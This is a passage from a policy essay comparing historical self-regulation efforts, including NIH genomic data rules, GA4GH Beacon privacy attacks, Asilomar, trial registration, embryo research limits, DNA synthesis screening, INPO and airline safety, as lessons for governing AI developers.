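The NIH's first policy on genome-wide association studies (GWAS) dates from 2007 and took effect in January 2008. Its main purpose was to get data into dbGaP, and it required NIH-funded researchers to deposit theirs. Some scientists objected. *Is the NIH policy for sharing GWAS data running the risk of being counterproductive?* argues that the burden was particularly heavy for teams that had started without NIH money and came under the policy only by later working with an NIH-funded partner. A large funder's rules can therefore reach researchers it didn't originally fund, since one NIH grant could bind a whole international collaboration.

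By 2014 other researchers had identified participants in supposedly anonymous collections, including the 1000 Genomes Project, as The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules* notes. That August the NIH (2014) issued its Genomic Data Sharing Policy, which extended the 2007 rules from association studies to large-scale genomic research. It told researchers to ask future participants for broad consent to the sharing and reuse of their data. It also shortened the original team's head start, letting dbGaP keep new human data private for six months before other approved researchers could use them.

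Since 2024 the NIH has mostly been tightening security. In January 2025 it began to require approved users to keep the data on systems that meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal cybersecurity standard. Among universities, the standard had previously applied mainly to those with defence and NASA contracts, according to CASC (2025), a coalition of academic computing centres. COGR, an association of research institutions, asked for more time (COGR, *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy*, 2025). The NIH refused, but it let institutions deviate from individual requirements in some circumstances. The rule applies to approved users whether or not the NIH funds them, according to guidance from the University of Maryland, Baltimore.

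In September 2025 the NIH also set common standards for the databases, whose controls had varied. The standards came fully into force on 25 February 2026. They require the databases to verify researchers' identities and log what users do, which gives the NIH records to audit. GAO regards its recommendation on monitoring as implemented. These changes came about 18 years after the first policy took effect, and only after an audit ordered by Congress.

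The NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy that December. It would require controlled access for eleven types of human data, including protein data and facial images, unless participants had explicitly agreed to open sharing and the institution judged the risk to be very low. A database that required only registration would no longer count as controlled. Under the draft, group frequencies, the data that caused the alarm in 2008, typically should not need controls. The agency took comments until 18 March 2026 and released them in *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (NIH, 2026).

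### The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health

No single funder could make rules for hospitals and laboratories all over the world. In January 2013, more than 50 people from eight countries met in New York to discuss how to link their data. They feared what a later white paper called "a hodge-podge of balkanized systems", like the incompatible medical records of American hospitals. Their answer was the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH). By early 2014, over 130 organisations in 40 countries had signed a letter of intent (Knoppers, 2014, *International ethics harmonization and the global alliance for genomics and health*). By 2021 the alliance had over 600 member organisations, including universities, hospitals, patient groups and companies.

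In 2014 the alliance published a framework for responsible data sharing. The framework bases its guidance on human rights to privacy, non-discrimination and fair procedure, as *Society and personal genome data* describes. It is advisory, and the alliance has no grants to withhold from members that ignore it.

Rehm, Page and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH*, explain how the alliance produces a technical standard. Experts in eight groups called Work Streams write the specifications, using requirements from 24 Driver Projects, which are existing genomic data programmes that agree to test the results. Each Driver Project is expected to provide the equivalent of at least two full-time staff. Before starting on something new, a Work Stream is encouraged to check whether another organisation already has a suitable standard. A panel of experts who did not work on the draft reviews it, followed by the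 alliance's Steering Committee.

GA4GH borrowed this approach from Internet standards bodies. It seldom seeks formal accreditation, though it has submitted some standards to the International Organization for Standardization, especially those hospitals may need. An organisation adopts a standard by building it into its software, and can adopt one without the others. Driver Projects have promised to help develop standards, but other users have no such duty.

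### Beacon, a privacy safeguard that leaked

GA4GH's Beacon project shows how technical standards and privacy can conflict. A hospital may hold a genome that would help a doctor elsewhere interpret a rare variant, but the doctor has no way of knowing. A beacon is a web service that lets the doctor ask whether any genome in a collection has, say, an A at a certain position on chromosome 1. The reply is only "yes" or "no". The genomes stay where they are, and the doctor can apply for access if the answer is yes. Twenty-five institutions had opened 250 data sets to such queries by the summer of 2016.

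In 2015, Suyash Shringarpure and Carlos Bustamante, geneticists at Stanford, showed in *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* that enough one-word answers from a beacon can reveal whether a person is in the collection, even though such answers had seemed safe. Everyone has many rare variants. If a small beacon returns "yes" for one of them, that may be a coincidence, but if it keeps returning "yes" for one person's rare variants, that person is almost certainly in it. In their simulations, 5,000 questions were enough to detect someone in a beacon of 1,000 people. They needed only 250 for a beacon they built from 65 Europeans. They also used 1,000 questions to find a real person's genome in a working beacon. As with Homer's test, they needed the person's genetic data first, and the harm came from what membership implied. Some beacons cover only people with a particular disease,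 so being in one reveals that the person has it.

Shringarpure and Bustamante suggested that beacons stop accepting anonymous questions and have a minimum size. Others tried changing how beacons respond. A beacon can return "yes" only when at least two people have the variant, but this hides the single match that doctors studying rare diseases are often looking for. It can limit how many questions each user may ask, though users can get round this by sharing their answers. It can also give some false answers. *Controlling the signal* (2017) describes a method for choosing which answers to falsify to mislead an attacker as much as possible and honest users as little as possible.

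GA4GH settled on tiered access. A beacon's operator can answer queries from anyone, only from registered users whose identity it knows, or only from people a committee has approved. The second version of the standard, which GA4GH approved in 2022, also lets operators give trusted users more than a yes or no. Attacks have also improved. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* (2025) describes a way to reconstruct parts of the genomes themselves from a beacon's summary statistics. Anyone planning tiered disclosure of AI test results should expect similar attacks, because outsiders can combine answers that reveal little on their own.

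### Why file formats spread more easily than privacy rules

The 1000 Genomes Project developed formats for storing DNA readings and lists of variants, and laboratories around the world adopted them before GA4GH existed to maintain them. A laboratory with its own format would have had to write its own software, and to convert its files whenever it worked with someone else. Each new user also made the formats more useful to the others, so funders didn't have to threaten laboratories into using them.

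Privacy rules have the opposite incentives. The researcher fills in the application, waits for a committee and pays for the secure computer system, but the benefit goes to participants, who will probably never know who used their data. A researcher who ignored the rules would save time and, at least until 2026, would probably not have been caught, so institutions had to enforce them. The NIH could threaten the funding of scientists who produced data. It could also deny access to scientists who wanted to use the data, which worked even on companies and foreign universities that had never had an NIH grant.

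Beacon falls in between. A doctor gains from searching many beacons at once, but a hospital that sets one up takes on some privacy risk, mostly for the benefit of outsiders. This may be why only 25 institutions were taking part in 2016, when GA4GH had about 400 member organisations, although many of those had no genomes to share.

A convenient format does not make people share data, either. *Is useful research data usually shared?* (2020) examined 314 genome-wide association studies from 2010 and 2017. Their summary results were easy to share and useful to other researchers, yet only 13 per cent of the papers gave the location of a complete set. That figure rose from 3 per cent in 2010 to 23 per cent in 2017. The NIH's restrictions on group frequencies were in force throughout and may partly explain why so few papers did this, but scientists could still have said where to apply for the data.

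GA4GH could not make companies share data. Myriad kept its *BRCA* findings secret and stayed out of the comparisons that other laboratories organised. The alliance's BRCA Challenge therefore pooled what everyone else had made public. Several of Myriad's new competitors contributed data to the public databases that the Challenge used.

### The gaps between countries

GA4GH's standards have spread more widely than access to data. Its participants came from more than 90 countries by 2021, but Rehm and colleagues acknowledge that data from individual healthcare systems are rarely accessible to outsiders. Some countries do not let patients' records leave at all. The alliance's main answer is federated analysis, in which researchers send their software to each country's database and take away only the results. This works only if the databases use compatible formats and interfaces. The European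 Genome-Phenome Archive, a European counterpart to dbGaP, is also developing this way, with a central site that lists the available data and local sites that keep the genomes. *The Portuguese Beacon* (2026) describes the same division, in which descriptions of data sets are public and an ethics committee approves access.

Governments have meanwhile begun to treat genomes as a security matter. In July 2026, Britain's Department of Health and Social Care issued guidance on access for approved users, *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). The United States has gone much further. Under NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela lost access to the agency's controlled data on 4 April 2025. Researchers in these countries, almost all of them in China, had made about 7 per cent of requests in 2023, and the committees had approved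 their requests about as often as anyone else's.

None of the 40 violations that GAO examined involved these countries. American intelligence officials worry that China could use the data to profile individuals or gain an advantage in drug development. The NIH also said that the identities of a few applicants had been in doubt, and that checking every request took too much work. Its officials told GAO that excluding foreign researchers can slow discovery in the United States too. A laboratory in Beijing can still use GA4GH's file formats but can no longer apply for dbGaP data.

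## Have other research communities made voluntary safety rules stick?

Genome scientists mostly made rules about data, and a laboratory that posted a sequence late put nobody in physical danger. Rules about dangerous experiments have to meet a higher standard, because one person who ignores them may be enough to cause harm.

An early attempt went badly. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to New York, asked colleagues to stop publishing results on nuclear fission because fission might lead to a new kind of bomb. Some refused. Szilard then suggested that journals register each paper, so that its authors got credit for being first, but hold it back until it was safe to release. Nobody could enforce that either. According to Aidinoff and Kaiser's *We've Been Here Before*, withholding papers also alerted Soviet physicists, who noticed that an American journal was printing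 fewer on fission, took this as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed their own government harder.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists did better in the 1970s with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. Researchers usually put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, told people on a summer course about a plan to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that carries tumour genes. Most laboratories used the bacterium *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, an instructor on the course, phoned Mertz's supervisor, Paul Berg, to argue against the experiment. Berg gave it up because he could not be certain his staff would be safe.

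By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and other laboratories were planning similar work. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that they did not already have. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. For other animal DNA, they asked researchers only to think carefully first. They admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated. They also asked the NIH to set up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

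No one could punish a laboratory that went ahead, and many scientists protested. Even so, the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as "universally observed", and Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, knew of no violations. Nobody inspected laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed, but anyone who broke the moratorium would have had trouble publishing the result. The request was also fairly easy to accept because it covered a small part of biology and everyone expected a meeting to review it within months. Cohen and Boyer, who stood to gain much by carrying on, had signed it.

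### Asilomar and the NIH guidelines

The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, most of them molecular biologists, with a few lawyers and 16 reporters who agreed to file no stories until it was over. The scientists decided, though not unanimously, that most of the research could go ahead if laboratories took precautions in proportion to the risk.

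The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution. For the safest experiments, researchers only had to wear a laboratory coat, avoid eating at the bench and follow similar routine rules. For the most dangerous, a laboratory needed airlocks, filtered air and showers at the exit. Riskier experiments also called for weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, so that an escape would matter less. The scientists wanted to defer a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. The weakened bacteria probably made agreement easier, because they let the scientists at the conference do nearly everything they wanted to do.

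The Asilomar recommendations were only advice, but the NIH's new advisory committee met on the day the conference ended and adopted them as interim rules for federally funded research. In June 1976 the NIH issued its own guidelines, which it described as stricter than the Asilomar advice (NIH, 1976). Its laboratories, grantees and contractors had to follow them. The director sent copies to about 25,000 grantees and contractors, and planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe their containment procedures. Other federal agencies then imposed the guidelines on the researchers they funded. The purely voluntary phase had lasted less than two years.

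The first version of the NIH guidelines covered only research that the NIH supported. By 1980 the guidelines also applied to any recombinant DNA work sponsored by an institution that received NIH money, even if the institution paid for that work itself or got the money elsewhere.

Companies without NIH money still did not have to follow the guidelines. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, reports that most chose to comply. They had good reason to, because Congress was threatening to regulate them, and a company that already followed the guidelines could argue that it did not need a law. Members introduced some sixteen bills over a few years, and in early 1977 people in Washington expected a law to pass and were arguing about what it would say. Two major bills got through committee, but neither reached the floor.

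By the time that threat faded, the guidelines had become much easier to follow. Experience suggested that scientists had overestimated the danger, and the NIH loosened its requirements several times. In 1981 it exempted most experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which about 80 per cent of studies used. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed going further by making the guidelines a voluntary code with no penalties. The committee instead voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Cook-Deegan thinks scientists would have broken the guidelines more often if they had been more burdensome or less flexible.

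The guidelines clearly changed how laboratories worked. It is harder to say whether they prevented accidents, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

### What happened to scientists who broke the guidelines

Cook-Deegan found two known violations. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. Ullrich apparently did not understand the difference between approval and certification at first. The laboratory discussed the problem on 4 February, but Ullrich still confirmed in early March that the experiment had worked, and he did not destroy the bacteria until 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified carrier, which was less safe than the first.

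The university announced the achievement in May without mentioning the first attempt. A reporter at *Science* made it public in September. The NIH and the university investigated and took no further action, but a federal judge in a later patent case found facts that both inquiries had missed. Nobody was in danger, and the NIH certified the original carrier that July. The episode still reflects poorly on self-reporting, because the laboratory said nothing in public for six months while scientists were racing to copy the gene.

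In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), deliberately broke the rules by putting recombinant DNA into two patients with a severe inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. A UCLA committee had been considering a related proposal for a year without reaching a decision. The plan he submitted in Israel did not mention recombinant DNA, and he told the doctors there only afterwards. The NIH withheld $162,283 from one of his grants and put conditions on the others. He appealed to the Departmental Appeals Board and lost (*UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340*, 1982). He also resigned as head of his department.

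The hospitals were abroad and the NIH had not paid for the treatment itself, but Cline still depended on American grants, so the punishment worked much as it would have for an experiment in Los Angeles.

### Who was left out at Asilomar

The main criticism of Asilomar is that scientists defined the problem to suit themselves. Senator Edward Kennedy complained, "They were making public policy, and they were making it in private." *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the biologists treated recombinant DNA as a problem of keeping germs inside the laboratory, which they knew how to do. The organisers kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda. The meeting also did not deal with the deliberate release of modified organisms, which later became the subject of long and bitter disputes over genetically modified crops.

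The criticism is largely fair. The participants did write that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems in the longer term, but they left those problems for later. The omission of weapons looks worse now. In 1982 the NIH's committee decided not to add a ban on weapons work to the guidelines because a 1972 treaty already prohibited it. The Soviet Union had signed that treaty but was secretly running an enormous germ weapons programme that used the new genetic techniques. An NIH guideline would not have stopped that programme, but the biologists had chosen to focus on accidents and leave deliberate misuse to others.

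The public got a say in recombinant DNA research because local politicians insisted on it. On the evening the NIH released its guidelines, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, opened a public hearing on the research. The city set up a review board of residents, which met in public twice a week that autumn and questioned the scientists. If the board failed to produce rules the council could accept, the city might ban the research. In February 1977 the council unanimously passed an ordinance that went beyond the federal guidelines by requiring regular site inspections and a local biohazards committee.

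Congress passed none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s, but Cambridge did adopt rules, and Johnson confirms that several states and local governments adopted ordinances. The National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the proposed controls became law is therefore accurate only at the federal level. Aidinoff and Kaiser see the scientists' own efforts as a small part of a much larger process, although people often cite Asilomar as proof that scientists can govern themselves. They also point out that Cambridge became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so strict rules did not drive the research away. The rules may have helped, since companies knew what the city would allow.

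Even some of the organisers later doubted that others should copy the meeting. Blue and Hogan report in *Getting democracy wrong* (2024) that many of them attended a reunion in 2000, where participants agreed that the original model was no longer appropriate. Biologists now had commercial interests that made them harder to trust as their own regulators, and the public was more divided. The model has remained popular anyway. Hurlbut argues in *Taking responsibility* (2025) that Asilomar's real legacy is this approach to self-regulation rather than any particular rule.

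In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers and entrepreneurs to the same conference centre and produced the 23 Asilomar AI Principles, which thousands of people signed. Blue and Hogan consider many of the principles vague, such as the call for a "healthy exchange" between researchers and policymakers. It would be hard to identify a breach of that principle, whereas the biologists of 1974 had named the experiments they wanted to stop, so a scientist could tell whether a colleague was breaking the moratorium.

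### How journal editors got companies to register trials

The problem for medical journal editors was that drug companies could run several trials of a drug and publish only the ones that went well. If a company has to register every trial before it starts, other people at least know which results are missing.

In September 2004, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. Trials already under way had until September 2005 to register. A 1997 US law already required registration for trials of treatments for serious diseases, but it did not cover many other trials. The editors could influence those too, in any country, because companies wanted to publish in leading journals to persuade doctors to prescribe their drugs.

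Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's registry, rose from 13,153 to 22,714. By 2007 it had passed 40,000, according to Public Citizen's *A Policy Study of Clinical Trial Registries and Results Databases*. In *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies*, Deborah Zarin, who ran the registry, credits the editors' announcement with the "avalanche". Scandals over the painkiller Vioxx and the antidepressant Paxil had also put companies under pressure, but the sharp rise came in the months around the editors' deadline. This is some of the clearest evidence that a gatekeeper outside government changed what companies did.

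Companies were more willing to register their trials than to describe them. The registration form has a field for the primary outcome, the main measure by which the researchers will judge the treatment. A company that leaves it blank can wait for the results and then emphasise whichever measure looks best. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that companies had left this field blank in 24 per cent of the 2,670 studies they registered in that period.

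Some companies complied much less than others. Jeffrey Drazen, the editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, published figures showing that Merck had completed one key registry field only 20 per cent of the time and Novartis only 3 per cent, as HealthDay reported. Many competitors had filled it in every time, so it was hard to argue that the requirement was impractical. Merck replied that it was committed to registering its trials. The editors could make this comparison only because the registry was public.

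The editors had much less power over results. Journals can refuse papers but cannot make a company submit one, and a company may not want to publish a disappointing trial. In 2007 ClinicalTrials.gov still held no results. GlaxoSmithKline had its own results database, which researchers used to show that the company's diabetes drug Avandia raised the risk of heart attacks. Other companies' unpublished results might have revealed similar risks.

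In 2007 Congress passed a law requiring many trials to report results, normally within a year of completion, but even this did not work very well. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre at Oxford reported in 2020 that only about 41 per cent of the trials due under the law had met the deadline, and about 64 per cent had reported results at all. Regulators could impose large daily fines but had not yet fined anyone. The editors' rule had done better at getting trials registered, probably because researchers who ignored it risked losing a paper in a leading journal.

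### The 14-day limit on embryo research

Many people objected to embryo research on moral grounds, so scientists could not settle the argument by collecting evidence about safety. Advisers proposed a time limit as a compromise. In 1979 an ethics board advising the US government suggested that researchers should not keep human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, and a British committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit in 1984. At about that stage an embryo can no longer split into twins, and the first sign of a body plan appears. The choice of day is partly arbitrary, but a limit in days is easy to understand and apply.

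Britain put the limit into law in 1990 and requires a licence for embryo research. The United States instead blocked federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation, largely by accident. Federal rules required the ethics board to review a project before it could be funded, but the board closed in 1980 when its budget went to another commission, so for years no project could qualify. The research carried on in private clinics, and Cook-Deegan notes that by refusing to fund it, the government lost the ability to control or even monitor it.

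The International Society for Stem Cell Research adopted the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory in its 2006 guidelines. The society cannot punish anyone, so it relies on universities, funders and journals to apply its guidelines. For a long time the limit was easy to follow, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams kept embryos alive for 12 or 13 days, then stopped to stay within the limit.

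In 2021 the society took longer experiments off its list of prohibited research and said that reviewers could consider them case by case, if the law allowed it and the public supported it. Critics complained that scientists had kept to the limit only until they were able to break it. The society's supporters could reply that a rule from the 1980s should not bind medicine for ever, and that countries with a law could keep their limit. But people who had accepted embryo research because of the limit had some reason to feel misled. In 2025 the society revised its guidelines again to deal with embryo-like structures made from stem cells, and prohibited growing them to the point where they might become viable.

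### The gene-edited children of 2018

Germline editing changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos, so any resulting children can pass the change on. Countries restricted it long before it was practical. Cook-Deegan, writing in about 1997, compares three approaches. Germany made it a crime, Britain barred its licensing authority from allowing it, and the NIH's committee said it would not "at present" consider proposals for it.

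The wording mattered sooner than people expected. In 1995 researchers proposed a way for a woman with an inherited disease of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell with a few genes of their own, to have a healthy child. Doctors would move the nucleus of her egg into a donor's egg, so the child would inherit the donor's mitochondrial genes, and a daughter could pass them on. This was very likely a crime in Germany, though it was far from the designer babies that legislators had worried about. The NIH's committee, by contrast, could have announced that it was willing to consider the idea.

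CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for editing genes, made the question of germline editing urgent. In December 2015, scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China convened an international summit in Washington. Its organisers stated that it would be "irresponsible" to use germline editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety issues and society broadly agreed that the particular use was appropriate. Participants did not have to sign anything, and no funder or journal promised to enforce the statement.

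Three years later, the organisers arrived in Hong Kong for a second summit and learned that one of their invited speakers, He Jiankui of the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, had edited the embryos of twin girls, who were by then about a month old. He had tried to alter the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. David Baltimore, who chaired the summit and had also been at Asilomar, let him speak and then told the audience, "There has been a failure of self-regulation by the scientific community."

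Baltimore and Lovell-Badge nevertheless defend the 2015 statement in *The Value and Limits of Statements from the Scientific Community*, because it gave the organisers an agreed standard by which to condemn the experiment at once. The two scientists knew of no further attempts when they wrote, but they were reluctant to credit the statements for this. They were right to be cautious, since prison is probably a stronger deterrent than a summit statement. A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

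Nearly every scientist in the field seems to have followed the 2015 statement. That would be an excellent record for a data-sharing rule, but here one scientist's breach produced three children with altered genes: the twins and a third child, born to another couple in 2019. The children may pass these changes on to their own children. Releasing a dangerous open-weight model would be just as hard to undo.

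### Screening orders for DNA

Biologists often buy DNA from companies that make whatever sequence a customer orders. Someone could use such a service to obtain part of a dangerous virus, so several of the largest companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009. Its members compete with each other, so it resembles an agreement among AI developers more closely than the scientists' and editors' rules do.

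The consortium's members follow a common protocol. They compare each order with the known sequences of dangerous organisms, check who the customer is, and have an expert review anything suspicious before deciding whether to fill the order. They also keep records. The consortium has claimed that its members represent about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

Screening costs money, and investigating a false alarm delays a legitimate customer, so a company outside the consortium can be cheaper and faster. Members gain a reputation for responsibility and some influence over future regulation, but most customers do not choose a supplier for its biosecurity. A buyer with bad intentions has good reason to look for a company that doesn't screen. Even if the 80 per cent figure is right, the remaining companies could be enough to supply such a buyer.

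In 2024, MIT researchers reported that most of the companies they had tested shipped material that screening should have caught. A terrorist would still have needed considerable skill to make a virus from the DNA. But the result is strong evidence that customers and governments can learn little about how well a company screens from its promise to do so. The consortium had published a protocol and its market share for years, but outsiders had to place orders to find out how much the industry missed.

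In 2024, the White House published a framework that would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from companies that screened their orders. Companies would then have had to screen to sell to American universities, whether or not they belonged to the consortium. In May 2025, just after the requirement was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

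In early 2026, American sellers of synthetic DNA still had no general legal duty to screen orders. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill that would create one and have the Commerce Department write the rules. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and the European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of a wider biotechnology law. Screening is cheap compared with most of what governments require of the drug industry. The leading sellers, who formed their consortium seventeen years earlier, say they already screen, but legislators were still trying to require it of their competitors.

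## When have competing companies policed one another's safety?

Like the gene synthesis companies, AI developers compete for customers, and a developer that spends an extra month testing a model may well lose some. Nuclear power, aviation, chemicals and stockbroking are therefore closer comparisons than genome science, although some of these industries are much more competitive than others.

Companies have one selfish reason to care how safe their competitors are. After a bad accident, people tend to blame the whole industry. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls finding that Americans did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. A careful company could not repair its reputation alone, so it had an interest in making the careless ones improve. But each company would still rather let the others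 bear the cost.

### How nuclear operators inspect each other

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut the flow of cooling water. Little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, but nobody had clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

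Later that year the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it from the start, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Senior executives of the member companies sit on its board, and members' dues paid for most of its $81.6 million budget in 2007.

About every two years, an INPO team spends roughly two weeks at each plant. Some of the team are engineers and managers from other companies, which lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The team watches the staff at work and compares what it sees with written objectives, which the companies helped to draw up and which often go further than the law. Reviewers who run a similar plant are hard to fool and can take good ideas back to their own plant. The team briefs the company's chief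 executive and lists what needs to improve. INPO gives the plant a numerical score and monitors it between visits. The American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a data platform on which a company can compare its reactors with each other and with the rest of the industry.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports on individual plants confidential. But Joseph Rees, a political scientist who published a history of the institute in 1994, described an annual meeting where its president showed the chief executives each company's latest results by name. The meeting was the executives' main chance to see how their companies compared, and none wanted theirs to rank last.

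If a company ignores INPO, INPO's head raises the matter first with the chief executive, then with the board of directors, and can finally suspend the company's membership. By 2007 INPO had never needed to do this. Suspension would make it hard for a company to get insurance. Operators insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which they jointly own and have authorised to read INPO's reports on them. Federal rules require a plant to carry insurance, so a plant that lost it might have to shut down.

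Nuclear companies also answer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants and can close them. INPO spent years privately criticising the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO sent a scathing letter to the company's directors in early 1988, and the two most senior executives soon left. King and Lenox count two occasions when INPO gave the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC then made its own inspection both times and ordered a shutdown once.

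Confidentiality helps the companies be frank. Members agree not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and they try to keep INPO documents out of lawsuits. However, the public cannot see the reports and has to rely on the NRC to use them well. In 1990, two members of Congress were concerned enough about this to request a review of the relationship between INPO and the NRC (GAO 1991). INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read their evaluations on site. If INPO finds a defect that the law requires a company to report, it must make sure that someone reports it.

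American nuclear plants have become much more reliable since INPO began. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63 per cent of the electricity it could have by running at full power all year, and its reactor shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91 per cent, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' total radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

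These are INPO's own figures, and it is hard to know how much of the improvement to credit to INPO. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. A plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly sells more electricity, so the companies would have wanted to fix many of these problems anyway. Every operator joined at the start, so there are no nonmembers to compare them with.

Reliability is also an imperfect guide to the risk of a severe accident. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the pressurised water. INPO's evaluators and the NRC's inspectors had missed the corrosion for years. INPO later called the discovery a defining moment for the industry and checked how every other plant had responded.

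Rees nevertheless considered INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents, and the improvement is large enough that INPO probably deserves much of the credit. But King and Lenox note that Rees also thought it had unusual advantages. It dealt with few companies, and they had the NRC, a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", behind them. Regulation also limited competition. Most of the companies had a monopoly on selling electricity in their area, so an operator in Ohio lost nothing by helping one in Georgia.

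### How airlines share their mistakes

Airlines compete much harder than nuclear operators did, but they also share safety information. In 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing 110 people, and TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island, killing 230. The transport secretary declared a goal of zero accidents (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2007). In February 1997 a White House commission led by Vice President Al Gore set a more realistic target of cutting the rate of fatal accidents by 80 per cent within ten years. GAO estimated that without any improvement, growth in air travel could lead to nine fatal commercial accidents a year by 2007.

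*A Stellar CAST* (Matthews, 2007) describes a coalition of manufacturers and airlines, one of several separate efforts that government and industry had begun before they joined forces in the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST). CAST also includes unions, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the airlines.

CAST began by studying past crashes to work out what had caused them and which changes would have saved the most lives, and its members agreed to make those changes. For example, crews sometimes flew working aircraft into mountains they could not see. A device that compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map can warn them in time. Airlines began installing these devices before the FAA required them on most airliners. According to GAO's *Aviation Safety*, the problems that the government and industry chose to work on had accounted for more than three-quarters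 of fatal commercial accidents between 1988 and 1997.

The industry also collects reports of close calls. *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation* describes how CAST began to search such reports for hazards before they caused a crash. Pilots have been able to report their mistakes to NASA since 1976. NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally does not punish an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Since 2007, airlines have also pooled flight data and pilots' reports through MITRE, a non-profit contractor. An airline can compare itself with the whole industry but cannot look up a particular competitor.

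Whether the airlines met the 80 per cent target depends on the measure. The *New York Times* found that the accident rate had fallen by 65 per cent in ten years, excluding the terrorist attacks of 2001, as AVweb's *Airlines Show Dramatic Safety Improvement* reported. *CAST Safety Enhancements* gives a fall of 83 per cent in the risk that a passenger will be killed, a measure in which a crash with no survivors counts for much more than one in which a single person dies. Both figures may be right, but there were so few fatal crashes each year that one or two more would have changed either noticeably. Airlines were also buying newer aircraft, and the FAA turned some of CAST's recommendations into law, so cooperation among the companies explains only part of the improvement.

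After February 2009, no American airline had a major fatal crash for almost 16 years. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. In existing records, investigators found more than 15,000 occasions in a little over three years when airliners and helicopters had come close to each other around that airport. Nobody had acted on this evidence. Government and industry have now moved CAST and similar groups into a new US Aviation Safety Team, which is meant to bring their data and decisions together.

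### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

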